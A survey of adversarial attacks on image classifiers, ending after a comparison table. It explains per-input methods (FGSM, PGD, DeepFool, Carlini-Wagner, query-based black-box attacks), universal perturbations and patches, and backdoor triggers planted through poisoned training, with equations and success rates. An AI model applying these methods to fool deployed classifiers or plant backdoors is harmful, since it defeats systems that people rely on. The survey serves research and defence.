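# Per-input adversarial perturbations and universal trigger patches as attacks on image classifiers

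## Image classifiers and the kinds of attack compared

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "banana", "stop sign" or the name of an employee. Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on large sets of labelled examples. Researchers have known since 2013 that an attacker can make these networks err by changing the picture in ways that a person would overlook or think harmless. The study of attacks on these and other learned systems is called adversarial machine learning.

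Some attacks require the attacker to compute a separate change for each photograph. Others use one fixed pattern, such as faint noise or a printed sticker, that works on almost any photograph. A fixed pattern may exploit a weakness that an ordinary network already has, or it may work only because someone tampered with the network's training.

### From pixels to a label

A neural network receives a picture as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a greyscale image of h by w pixels as a vector x with hw entries, one brightness per pixel, and a colour image as a vector with 3hw entries, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Some papers use values from 0 to 255, and others rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers trained on ImageNet (a collection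 of photographs in 1,000 classes), has 150,528 values and is therefore a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

The network passes this vector through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

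softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "pig", "wild boar" and "airliner" into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability, here "pig".

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In this example, the loss is about 0.4 if the picture shows a pig and 2.4 if it shows an airliner. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes a training algorithm that takes each training image x with correct label y and computes the loss L(θ(x), y), where θ is the model, and then the gradient of the loss. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The algorithm moves every weight a little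 in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set.

An attacker can use the same method but keep the weights fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. In an example from MIT lecture notes, adding noise too faint to see makes a classifier label a photograph of a pig "airliner".

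The classifier divides the space of images into regions, one or more for each label, and the surfaces between these regions are its decision boundary. On the boundary between "pig" and "airliner", the two logits are equal and no other is higher. An attack on an unmodified model succeeds when it moves the image across one of these surfaces.

### Attacks at the time of use and attacks on training

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks first by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, which happens at deployment, the attacker alters an input to change a finished model's prediction without changing the model. The altered input is an adversarial example, which the NIST glossary defines as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification" or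 other misbehaviour. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or modifies training data or interferes with the model's parameters directly. In backdoor poisoning, the resulting model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular pattern, and behaves normally otherwise.

Three of the attacks compared here are evasion and the fourth is backdoor poisoning.

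| Attack | What the attacker changes | When | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input perturbation | One specific image, usually by a little at many pixels | At the time of use, with a new computation for each image | The image, and either the model's weights, its answers to queries, or a similar model |
| Universal perturbation | Any image, by adding one faint pattern across the whole of it | One computation in advance, then a simple addition | A sample of images, the model or a similar one, and a way to alter incoming images |
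| Universal patch | Any image or scene, by covering a small part of it | One computation in advance, then placement | A sample of images, the model or similar ones, and a way to put the patch in view |
| Backdoor trigger | The training data, the training code or the weights, and later the image | Before deployment, and again at the time of use | The power to tamper with the model's making, and usually a way to put the trigger in view |

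The table combines two separate distinctions: whether many images share one pattern, and whether the model has been tampered with. Per-input perturbations and universal patches both attack untampered models, but only the patches can be reused across images. Backdoor attacks require a tampered model, and their triggers are often, but not always, reusable. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors in which a generator network produces a new trigger for every image, so there is no single pattern that a defender could recover and look for.

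NIST's terminology does not follow these distinctions. Its glossary calls an attack "functional" if the attacker optimised it for a set of data instead of for each data point, and Vassilev and colleagues classify universal perturbations as functional. They also apply the word to backdoor triggers that spread through the whole image or change with the input, so a functional attack in NIST's sense need not be a fixed pattern.

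### Two meanings of "trigger"

The word "trigger" is a major source of confusion in this literature. Vassilev and colleagues use it in their chapter on poisoning for the pattern that activates a backdoor, and in their chapter on evasion for an innocuous-looking object that makes an ordinary model misclassify. Other writers blur this distinction deliberately. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that models trained on clean data by standard methods contain "natural backdoors".

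 Its examples include a patch that works on a normally trained VGG16, a widely used image network, with no poisoning anywhere in its history.

Universal patches and perturbations can look like backdoor triggers, and both make a model err on many images, but they differ in origin. The attacker has to find a universal patch or perturbation for a model that has not been tampered with, and the model's weights determine what it looks like. To plant a backdoor trigger, the attacker first chooses a pattern, such as a yellow square or a pair of glasses, and the model then learns to respond to it during training. Strictly speaking, only the planted pattern is a backdoor trigger, whatever term a given paper uses.

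The difference matters to anyone inspecting a model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US research programme on detecting backdoored models, lists as a primary concern that a detector may react to a natural vulnerability and report a clean model as tampered with. The detector would be wrong that someone had altered the model, but an attacker could still exploit the vulnerability.

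### Goals, sizes and success rates

A targeted attack aims for a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner call the untargeted attack strictly less powerful. They also point out that the difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target, since getting a cat classified as a dog may be much easier than getting it classified as a lorry. They therefore report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. Backdoor attacks are usually targeted.

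Researchers measure the size of a change with a norm, a rule that reduces the whole list of pixel differences to one number. Three are in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ at all.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. It can stay small even if many pixels change slightly.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, with no limit on how many values change.

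The perturbation budget, often written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an image, as measured by the chosen norm. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three norms (L0, L2 and L∞) matches human perception exactly.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) limits its patterns to an L∞ norm of 10 on the scale of 0 to 255, or to an L2 norm of 2,000. The average ImageNet picture has norms of about 250 and 50,000, so both limits are about 4% of the picture's norm, and the pattern is nearly invisible. A square patch covering 5% of a 224-by-224 picture is about 50 pixels wide. It leaves the other 95% of the picture untouched, but can change values inside the square by the full 255. Which attack is larger therefore depends on the norm. A pattern that alters every pixel is about 20 times the size of the patch by L0, which counts changed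 pixels, but the patch can be 25 times the size of the pattern by L∞, which measures the largest change to any value.

Perturbations computed for a single image can be even smaller. Carlini and Wagner made one ImageNet classifier err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) cites an attack that fooled a classifier on most images by changing one pixel in a 32-by-32 image, 0.1% of its area. That attack was untargeted and computed a separate change for each image. The patch in *Adversarial Patch* needed far more area, but it had to produce a chosen label on any image and at any position.

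Success has two main measures, and they are not interchangeable. The fooling rate, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use, is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the pattern v:

fooling rate = P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) )

where k(x) is the classifier's label for x. It compares the model with itself and not with the truth, so an image that the model had wrong and now gets right also counts as fooled. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that receive the label the attacker wanted. A fooling rate of 90% is thus a weaker result than a targeted attack success rate of 90%. The second measure has a quirk of its own. Unless the testers leave out images that already belong to the target class, a trigger with no effect at all would score about 10% on an accurate classifier with ten equally common classes.

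Backdoor attacks are also described by their clean accuracy and poisoning rate. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images, without the trigger, that the model labels correctly. A stealthy attacker wants to keep it unchanged. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered.

### What the attacker can read and what the attacker can write

NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. For evasion, the essential knowledge is the weights, which let the attacker compute gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit images and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between, for example knowing the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and justify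 studying white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. Transfer narrows the gap between black-box and white-box attacks, because an attacker can train a substitute model, compute the attack on it, and often find that it also works on the target.

The access discussed so far is read access, but a backdoor attacker needs write access, to slip images into the training set, alter the training code or edit the weights. Not all backdoor attacks require control of both training data and test data, although Vassilev and colleagues state that they are the only attacks in the literature that do. Vassilev and colleagues themselves mention backdoors that enter through source code, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated "semantic" backdoors, which respond to something already present in ordinary inputs, such as a certain name in a film review, so the attacker doesn't have to add anything at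 the time of use.

### How earlier reviews drew the comparison

Three papers from 2020 directly compared backdoors with evasion and reached different conclusions about which gives the attacker more. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) call the universal patch a "ghost" backdoor because it has much the same effect as a backdoor but is an intrinsic property of the model, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. They note that an attacker can choose a backdoor trigger freely, whereas the form of a universal patch depends on the model, and that backdoor triggers usually succeed much more often, especially in targeted attacks.

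Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) draw a similar contrast in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*. They identify the key feature of a backdoor trigger as its independence from both the input and the model. Evasion attacks can also cover many inputs and transfer between models, they write, but are less effective. They say that the same trigger works on any *poisoned* model, so its independence from the model is limited to those. There is no reason to expect an arbitrary yellow square to affect a model that the attacker never poisoned, while a universal patch may well transfer to it.

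Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that a pixel-pattern backdoor has the same effect as an adversarial patch but in a "strictly inferior threat model", because the attacker must modify the model rather than only observe it. Their comparison table shows what an attacker gains from this extra access. A backdoor pattern can be both universal and small, down to a single pixel on ImageNet, and they do not attribute this combination to universal perturbations or patches. Backdoors inserted through the training code can also work without any change to the input at the time of use, and can switch the model to a different task. Some adversarial examples can also switch the task, but the one they cite covers almost 90% of the image.

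The disagreement is mostly about what to count. Gao and Goldblum and their colleagues look at the moment of use, when the trigger is already in place and outperforms anything an attacker could find in a model that hasn't been tampered with. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also count the effort of planting the trigger. That takes much less effort when the victim is a company that trains on images scraped from the web, or downloads a finished model from a stranger, than when it is one that collects its own data and trains in-house.

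## Computing a perturbation for one image

A per-input perturbation is the solution to an optimisation problem about one picture. The attacker holds the classifier and the picture fixed and searches for a change δ that makes the classifier err. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the problem in its most common form. For an image x with correct label y and a classifier with weights θ, the attacker must

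find the δ that maximises L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

where L is the loss and ε is the perturbation budget. The last condition keeps every pixel value in the valid range. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss for a chosen label t, which raises the probability of t. Carlini and Wagner reverse the roles of the two quantities: they insist on the label t and look for the smallest δ that produces it.

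The image enters this problem in three ways. Its pixel values fix the centre of the region that the search may not leave, its label fixes which loss the attacker wants to raise, and the gradients that guide the search are those of the network at x and at points close to x. A second photograph changes all of these, so the attacker has to solve the problem again. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the average loss under attack as

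E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over images and their labels. The maximum is inside the average, so every image has its own δ.

The first attack of this kind on deep networks, from 2013, used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, the attacker minimises c·‖x − x′‖² plus the loss for the target label, where x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. The attacker repeats this search with different values of c until the change is as small as possible.

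### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the network once, backpropagates to get the gradient of the loss for every pixel value, and keeps only the signs. If the gradient for three pixel values is 0.002, −0.5 and 0.03, and the budget is 4 on the scale of 0 to 255, the attacker changes the values by +4, −4 and +4. The first value has far less influence than the second, but changing it less would gain nothing because the L∞ limit applies to each value separately. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives a well-known example in which a change of 0.007 per value, on the network's input scale, makes GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a photograph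 of a panda as a gibbon.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes are enough. Suppose a classifier computes one score, s(x) = w·x + b, and answers "pig" if the score is positive and "airliner" if it is negative. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ. To lower the score of a pig as far as the budget allows, the attacker sets δ = −ε·sign(w). Every term of the sum then has the same sign, and the score falls by

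ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. With an average weight size of 0.001 and a change of 4/255 per input, the shift is 0.0157 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 2.4. A picture with a score of 2, which a logistic model would call "pig" with 88% probability, drops to about −0.4 and becomes an "airliner". Each input contributes only about 0.000016 to the shift. If the attacker chose the signs at random instead, most contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.006 (assuming that all the weights are the same size).

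In this linear model, the best change to a photograph depends only on its class. The gradient of the loss is w multiplied by a number, and x affects only the size of that number, which the sign function discards. Every pig therefore gets −ε·sign(w) and every airliner gets +ε·sign(w). Goodfellow and colleagues applied this method to a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Linearity thus explains why small changes suffice, but not why each image needs its own, because a purely linear two-class model would need only one pattern and its negative.

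Deep networks are also less linear than this account assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) studied piecewise linear networks and found that an image and its FGSM version lay on different linear pieces. The output also changed slope more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. However, Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial example on two data sets and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because an output that changes slope often may still be nearly linear if each change is slight. The linear account seems to be a good approximation over short distances, but not an exact description.

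### Many small steps

A single large step can miss, because the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss at the far end of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
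4. Project the result back into the allowed region: return any value that has moved more than ε from the original to that limit, and clip values that fall outside the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2, usually for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

With ε = 4 and α = 1 on the scale of 0 to 255, a pixel value of 100 must stay between 96 and 104. If the attack starts at x and the first four steps increase the value, it reaches 104, and a fifth upward step has no effect. The attacker then rounds the pixel values to whole numbers, as an image file requires. Rounding can make very small perturbations fail, and Carlini and Wagner repair them by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

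The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, so a search of this kind could in principle get stuck on a poor one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The loss levelled off after a few steps and ended at nearly the same value each time, with no outliers. The angle between two of the resulting perturbations was typically close to 90 degrees, so they had little in common. A single image therefore has many different perturbations that work about equally well, and an attacker can find one from a random starting point.

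Croce and Hein identify two reasons PGD can still fail that are unrelated to the strength of the classifier. A fixed step size may be wrong for the model, and the cross-entropy loss may give no usable gradient. If the network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. On one model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, this happened at almost every pixel, and PGD had no effect until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant.

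*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) contains a more recent example of this kind of misleading failure. It tested attacks on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network that processes a picture as a sequence of small squares. Its PGD attack left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 97.28% for every budget up to 64/255, while a single FGSM step at 8/255 cut accuracy to 22.58%. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, so its steps were probably far too small.

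### The nearest decision boundary

FGSM and PGD start from a budget and raise the loss as far as it allows. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, instead ask how far the image is from the nearest decision boundary. For the linear two-class model, geometry gives an exact answer. The shortest way to the boundary runs at right angles to it, and the smallest change in the L2 norm is

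r = −( s(x) / ‖w‖² ) · w

with length |s(x)| / ‖w‖. As with FGSM, the photograph affects only the length of this change and which way along w it points.

For a real network with many classes, DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point and repeats the calculation. For each class k other than the original one, k₀, it computes the difference in score, fₖ − fₖ₀, and the gradient of that difference, wₖ. The estimated distance to the boundary with class k is |fₖ − fₖ₀| / ‖wₖ‖. The algorithm picks the class with the smallest distance and moves the image to that estimated boundary:

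r = ( |fₖ − fₖ₀| / ‖wₖ‖² ) · wₖ

The true boundary curves, so the image may not have crossed it, and the algorithm recomputes the scores and gradients at the new point and repeats until the label changes. The search tends to end exactly on the boundary, so the attacker multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image over.

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. It takes the step that looks best in each round, so it is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible change. Still, its average perturbations on two ImageNet classifiers had 0.19% and 0.27% of the image's L2 norm. FGSM needed perturbations more than ten times as large to fool the classifiers on 90% of images. DeepFool's perturbations were also roughly 15 to 20 times smaller than the 4% limit that the same research group later set for universal perturbations.

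### Attacks for testing defences

The Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for a small change, but it searches with a full optimiser and lets the attacker choose the wrong label. In its L2 version it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x + δ)ᵢ − Z(x + δ)ₜ , −κ )

where Z gives the logits, t is the target, κ sets how far the target's logit must lead the others, and a binary search finds a suitable c. Working with logits avoids the vanishing gradients of cross-entropy, and writing each pixel value as a tanh function of a new variable keeps it in the valid range without clipping.

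Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make tests of defences comparable. It runs four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The other two are FAB, which looks for a small perturbation, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. For all but two of more than 50 classifiers from papers that proposed robust models, AutoAttack found lower accuracy under attack than the papers had reported. It remains a standard test, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) evaluates its ImageNet models with AutoAttack and 100-step PGD, both at ε = 4/255.

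### Searching without gradients

Except for Square Attack, the methods so far require white-box access. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, note that attackers of commercial online services usually have only black-box access and see just a label or a confidence score. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, classify black-box attacks as score-based, decision-based or transfer-based.

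A score-based attack uses the numbers that the classifier returns for each class. One approach is to estimate the gradient from pairs of queries. The attacker makes a random pattern u of +1s and −1s, sends x + hu and x − hu for some small h, and computes the loss for each from the returned scores. This gives the estimate

g = ( L(x + hu) − L(x − hu) ) / 2h · u

One such estimate is very noisy, but the average over many random patterns approaches the true gradient, and the attacker can use that average to take a PGD step. Other score-based attacks don't estimate the gradient. Square Attack changes the values in a randomly placed square and keeps the change only if the loss rises. AutoAttack runs it with a limit of 5,000 queries per image.

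This comparison fails if the classifier returns only a label, because a slight change to x usually doesn't change the label. A decision-based attack can instead start on the other side of the decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reviews many attacks, including the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise. It moves this image towards x in small, partly random steps and rejects any step that brings back the correct label. The result is an image close to x, just across the boundary.

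Transfer-based attacks rely on a substitute model, or surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) studies a setting in which the attacker sends the target no queries while computing the perturbation. The main difficulty is that the perturbation may fit the surrogate too closely. Wang and colleagues find that plain iterative FGSM (PGD without the random start) transfers worst of the gradient-based attacks they compare. Two common remedies are to carry over part of the previous steps' direction (momentum) and to average the gradient over resized, shifted or blended copies of the image.

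All these methods still solve the problem for one image. The scores and labels the attacker collects describe the classifier near x, and a transferred perturbation comes from the surrogate's gradients near x.

### Success on undefended classifiers

The table gives white-box results for untargeted attacks under the L∞ norm, with budgets expressed as a share of the full pixel range. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. ResNet-50 is a widely used convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image.

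| Source | Classifier | Attack | Budget | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Linear softmax model, MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Maxout network, MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | Small convolutional network, MNIST | FGSM | 0.3 | 93.6% |
| *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods*, 2025 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 8/255 (0.03) | 77.4% |
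| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | FGSM | 16/255 (0.06) | 49.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Iterative FGSM, 10 steps | 16/255 (0.06) | 99.6% |

The early budgets were large. A change of 0.25 is plainly visible, although people can still read the digits because they are almost purely black and white. In the two ResNet-50 results, replacing one large step with ten small ones under the same budget raises the share of images that fool the network from about half to almost all. Several more elaborate iterative attacks in the same comparison reach 100%.

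The gap between single-step and iterative attacks is wider when the attack is targeted. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner tested Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, and let each attack change the image as much as it needed. Every L∞ attack they tried could make the classifier mislabel every image, with an average change of about one brightness level in 255. When the target was a random class, FGSM succeeded on 2% of images, iterative FGSM on 99% and their own attack on 100%. A single step can easily move an image out of its correct class, but reaching a particular other class usually takes several corrections.

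Vision transformers are vulnerable to surrogate attacks too. *Energon* (2025) inferred the architectures of two Google transformers from the power use and temperature of the graphics processor running them, then attacked substitutes with the same architectures. The images fooled the smaller model 83% of the time with FGSM and 95% with PGD, and the larger one 99% of the time with either. Such close substitutes favour the attacker. But when Awad and colleagues tested a wider mix of undefended surrogates and targets, the targets still labelled about a third of the images correctly at 16/255.

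Even with full access to the model, an attack can fail on many images. *RAID* (2025) tested detectors that classify pictures as real or AI-generated and reports that they generally lack robustness to white-box PGD. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), however, found that PGD succeeded on at most 62% of images against a detector built on DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision transformer. The paper suggests that DINOv2's loss is smoother, with fewer of the sharp gradients that PGD exploits. That may be right, but a badly chosen step size or loss can also lower the success rate, so the result does not rule out a stronger attack.

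## Computing one perturbation for most images

The attacks described so far search for a change that suits one picture, whereas a universal perturbation has to work on most pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2016 that such perturbations exist for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. By their definition, a vector v is a universal perturbation for a classifier k if it meets two conditions:

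‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The second condition sets a minimum fooling rate over natural images x. The subscript p specifies the norm, such as 2 or ∞. Here δ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail, although in the previous section it was a perturbation. With δ = 0.2, the pattern must change the label of at least 80% of natural images. Any wrong label counts, and v need not be the smallest pattern that works, as long as it stays within the limit.

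### Adding up pushes to the boundary

The 2016 algorithm builds v from a sample of images and uses DeepFool, the nearest-boundary attack, as a subroutine:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image xᵢ and check whether v already changes its label. If it does, skip the image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change r that pushes xᵢ + v across the nearest decision boundary.
4. Add r to v, and project the result back into the limit.
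5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on the whole sample. Stop if it has reached 1 − δ, and otherwise go through the images again.

Under an L∞ limit, projection clips each value, as in PGD. Under an L2 limit, it shrinks the whole pattern in proportion.

Each push suits only one image, and clipping or a later push can undo it, so the algorithm needs several passes. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, point out that different images often pull v in conflicting directions, so it oscillates and may settle on a poor pattern. The result also depends on the order of the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got five patterns for GoogLeNet by shuffling the sample. The patterns looked alike but were nearly at right angles to each other, with a cosine of at most 0.1 between any two. A network therefore has many universal perturbations, just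 as a single image has many per-input ones.

### Raising the average loss

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, replaced this procedure with a simpler one. They look for the v that solves

max over v of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x + v, y) ], subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here the maximum is outside the average, not inside it as for per-input attacks, so all images share one v. At the same budget, the best universal perturbation can never raise the average loss more than the best per-input perturbations, because a per-input attacker could use v on every image. In practice the gap is large. Shafahi and colleagues note that per-input changes of 2 per pixel value are often enough to degrade an ImageNet classifier considerably, while universal perturbations usually have a limit of 10.

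The attacker solves the problem with a variant of PGD. In each step, the attacker adds v to a batch of images, averages the gradient over the batch, and uses the sign of that average to update v.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a pattern can reach a high average loss by making the classifier extremely wrong on a few images. Suppose one pattern gives three images losses of 30, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives each of them a loss of 4. The first has the higher average, about 10, but the classifier still assigns the correct class a probability of 90% on two of the images. With the second pattern, that probability is below 2% on all three. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss at β. With β = 9, the averages become 3.1 and 4, so the second pattern scores higher. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) uses the same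 cap.

Shafahi and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 5,000 training images, running each for ten passes. The 2016 algorithm cut GoogLeNet's accuracy on unseen images from 69.7% to 40.7% in 9,856 seconds. The averaged-loss method cut it to 19.8% in 482 seconds. On VGG-16, the 2016 algorithm cut accuracy to 36.0% and the averaged-loss method cut it to 22.5% in about a sixth of the time. More passes might have narrowed the gap, but the 2016 algorithm would have taken even longer. *CIVA* (2026) still uses the averaged-loss method, in an attack that adds one pattern to every video frame an AI agent receives.

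### Fooling rates in 2016

For their main experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. The table gives fooling rates for six networks. The last column shows how well each network's L∞ pattern worked on the other five.

| Network | L2 limit of 2,000 | L∞ limit of 10 | L∞ pattern on the other five networks |
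|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

The L∞ patterns fooled the classifiers almost as often on the validation images as on the images used to compute them, with a difference of at most two percentage points. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. On CaffeNet, random vectors with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed only 10% of labels, compared with about 85% for the computed pattern. The pattern must therefore exploit something that the decision boundaries near different images have in common.

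Transfer was strongest between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, or the two small networks VGG-F and CaffeNet. The patterns that worked best on their own network did not transfer best. VGG-19's pattern had the lowest L∞ fooling rate on its own network, but it fooled every other network in the table on more than half of the images. An attacker who doesn't know the target network would do better to compute the pattern on VGG-19 than on VGG-F.

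### Dominant labels and chosen labels

The algorithm accepts any wrong label, but the errors are spread very unevenly. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with one node per label and an arrow from label i to label j wherever the pattern sent most images of class i to j. The graph had separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster led to a single label. They call these the dominant labels and suggest that these labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from many images.

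Later work suggests a related explanation, that the classifier treats the pattern itself as an image. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) show a pattern that a classifier labels "safe" (the strongbox) even with no photograph underneath. Enlarged crops of the pattern get other labels, including "brain coral" and "puck". They also cite earlier evidence that a universal perturbation influences the logits of the combined picture more than the photograph does.

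A targeted version minimises the average of L(θ, x + v, t) for a chosen label t. This is harder because the same pattern has to make the classifier assign t to images of every class, and t need not be a dominant label. Targeted patterns often contain visible features of the target class.

### Patterns made without training images

Both methods need a sample of images like those the classifier will see. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, removed this requirement. Their method feeds the pattern alone into the network and makes the convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible. It minimises

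loss = −log( a₁(v) · a₂(v) · … · a_K(v) )

where aᵢ(v) is the average activation at layer i and K is the number of layers. The product rewards patterns that excite every layer, because one weak layer pulls the whole product down. With a photograph underneath, these spurious responses drown out the features that the later layers need. The attacker starts from random noise, follows the gradient, and clips the pattern to ±10 after each step. The method is not quite free of data, since one of its two stopping rules checks the fooling rate on a small held-out set of images.

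The resulting patterns fooled VGG-F on 81.6% of validation images but VGG-19 on only 43.6%. On networks other than the one they were computed for, their average fooling rate was 41%. Mopuri and Garg argue that such patterns adapt better to a new kind of data than those from the 2016 method. When they applied patterns from ImageNet classifiers to networks trained on Places-205, a collection of scenes, the fooling rates changed by 4 to 19 percentage points, compared with 19 to 30 for the 2016 method. However, the 2016 patterns started from much higher rates, so if all these changes were decreases, the 2016 patterns still fooled more images on the new networks.

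Later data-free methods optimise the perturbation on proxy images. Some use random noise or artificial jigsaw pictures, and others synthesise images that the network confidently assigns to each class. Lee and colleagues make their proxies from the unfinished perturbation itself. They add noise to it, crop random regions and enlarge them, then optimise the perturbation to fool the network on these crops, with more weight on those it affects least. They also rotate, rescale or shuffle the proxies so that the perturbation does not fit one network too closely.

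The next table compares four methods at an L∞ limit of 10, with each pattern tested on the network used to compute it. The two later rows use AlexNet instead of the very similar CaffeNet, and the 2023 figures come from Lee and colleagues.

| Method | Uses images? | CaffeNet or AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2016 | Yes | 93.3% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
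| Mopuri and Garg, 2017 | No | 80.9% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 56.4% | – |
| *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, 2023 | Yes | 97.4% | 98.4% | 97.7% | 92.1% | 94.0% |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | No | 91.8% | 96.3% | 94.7% | 81.4% | 85.7% |

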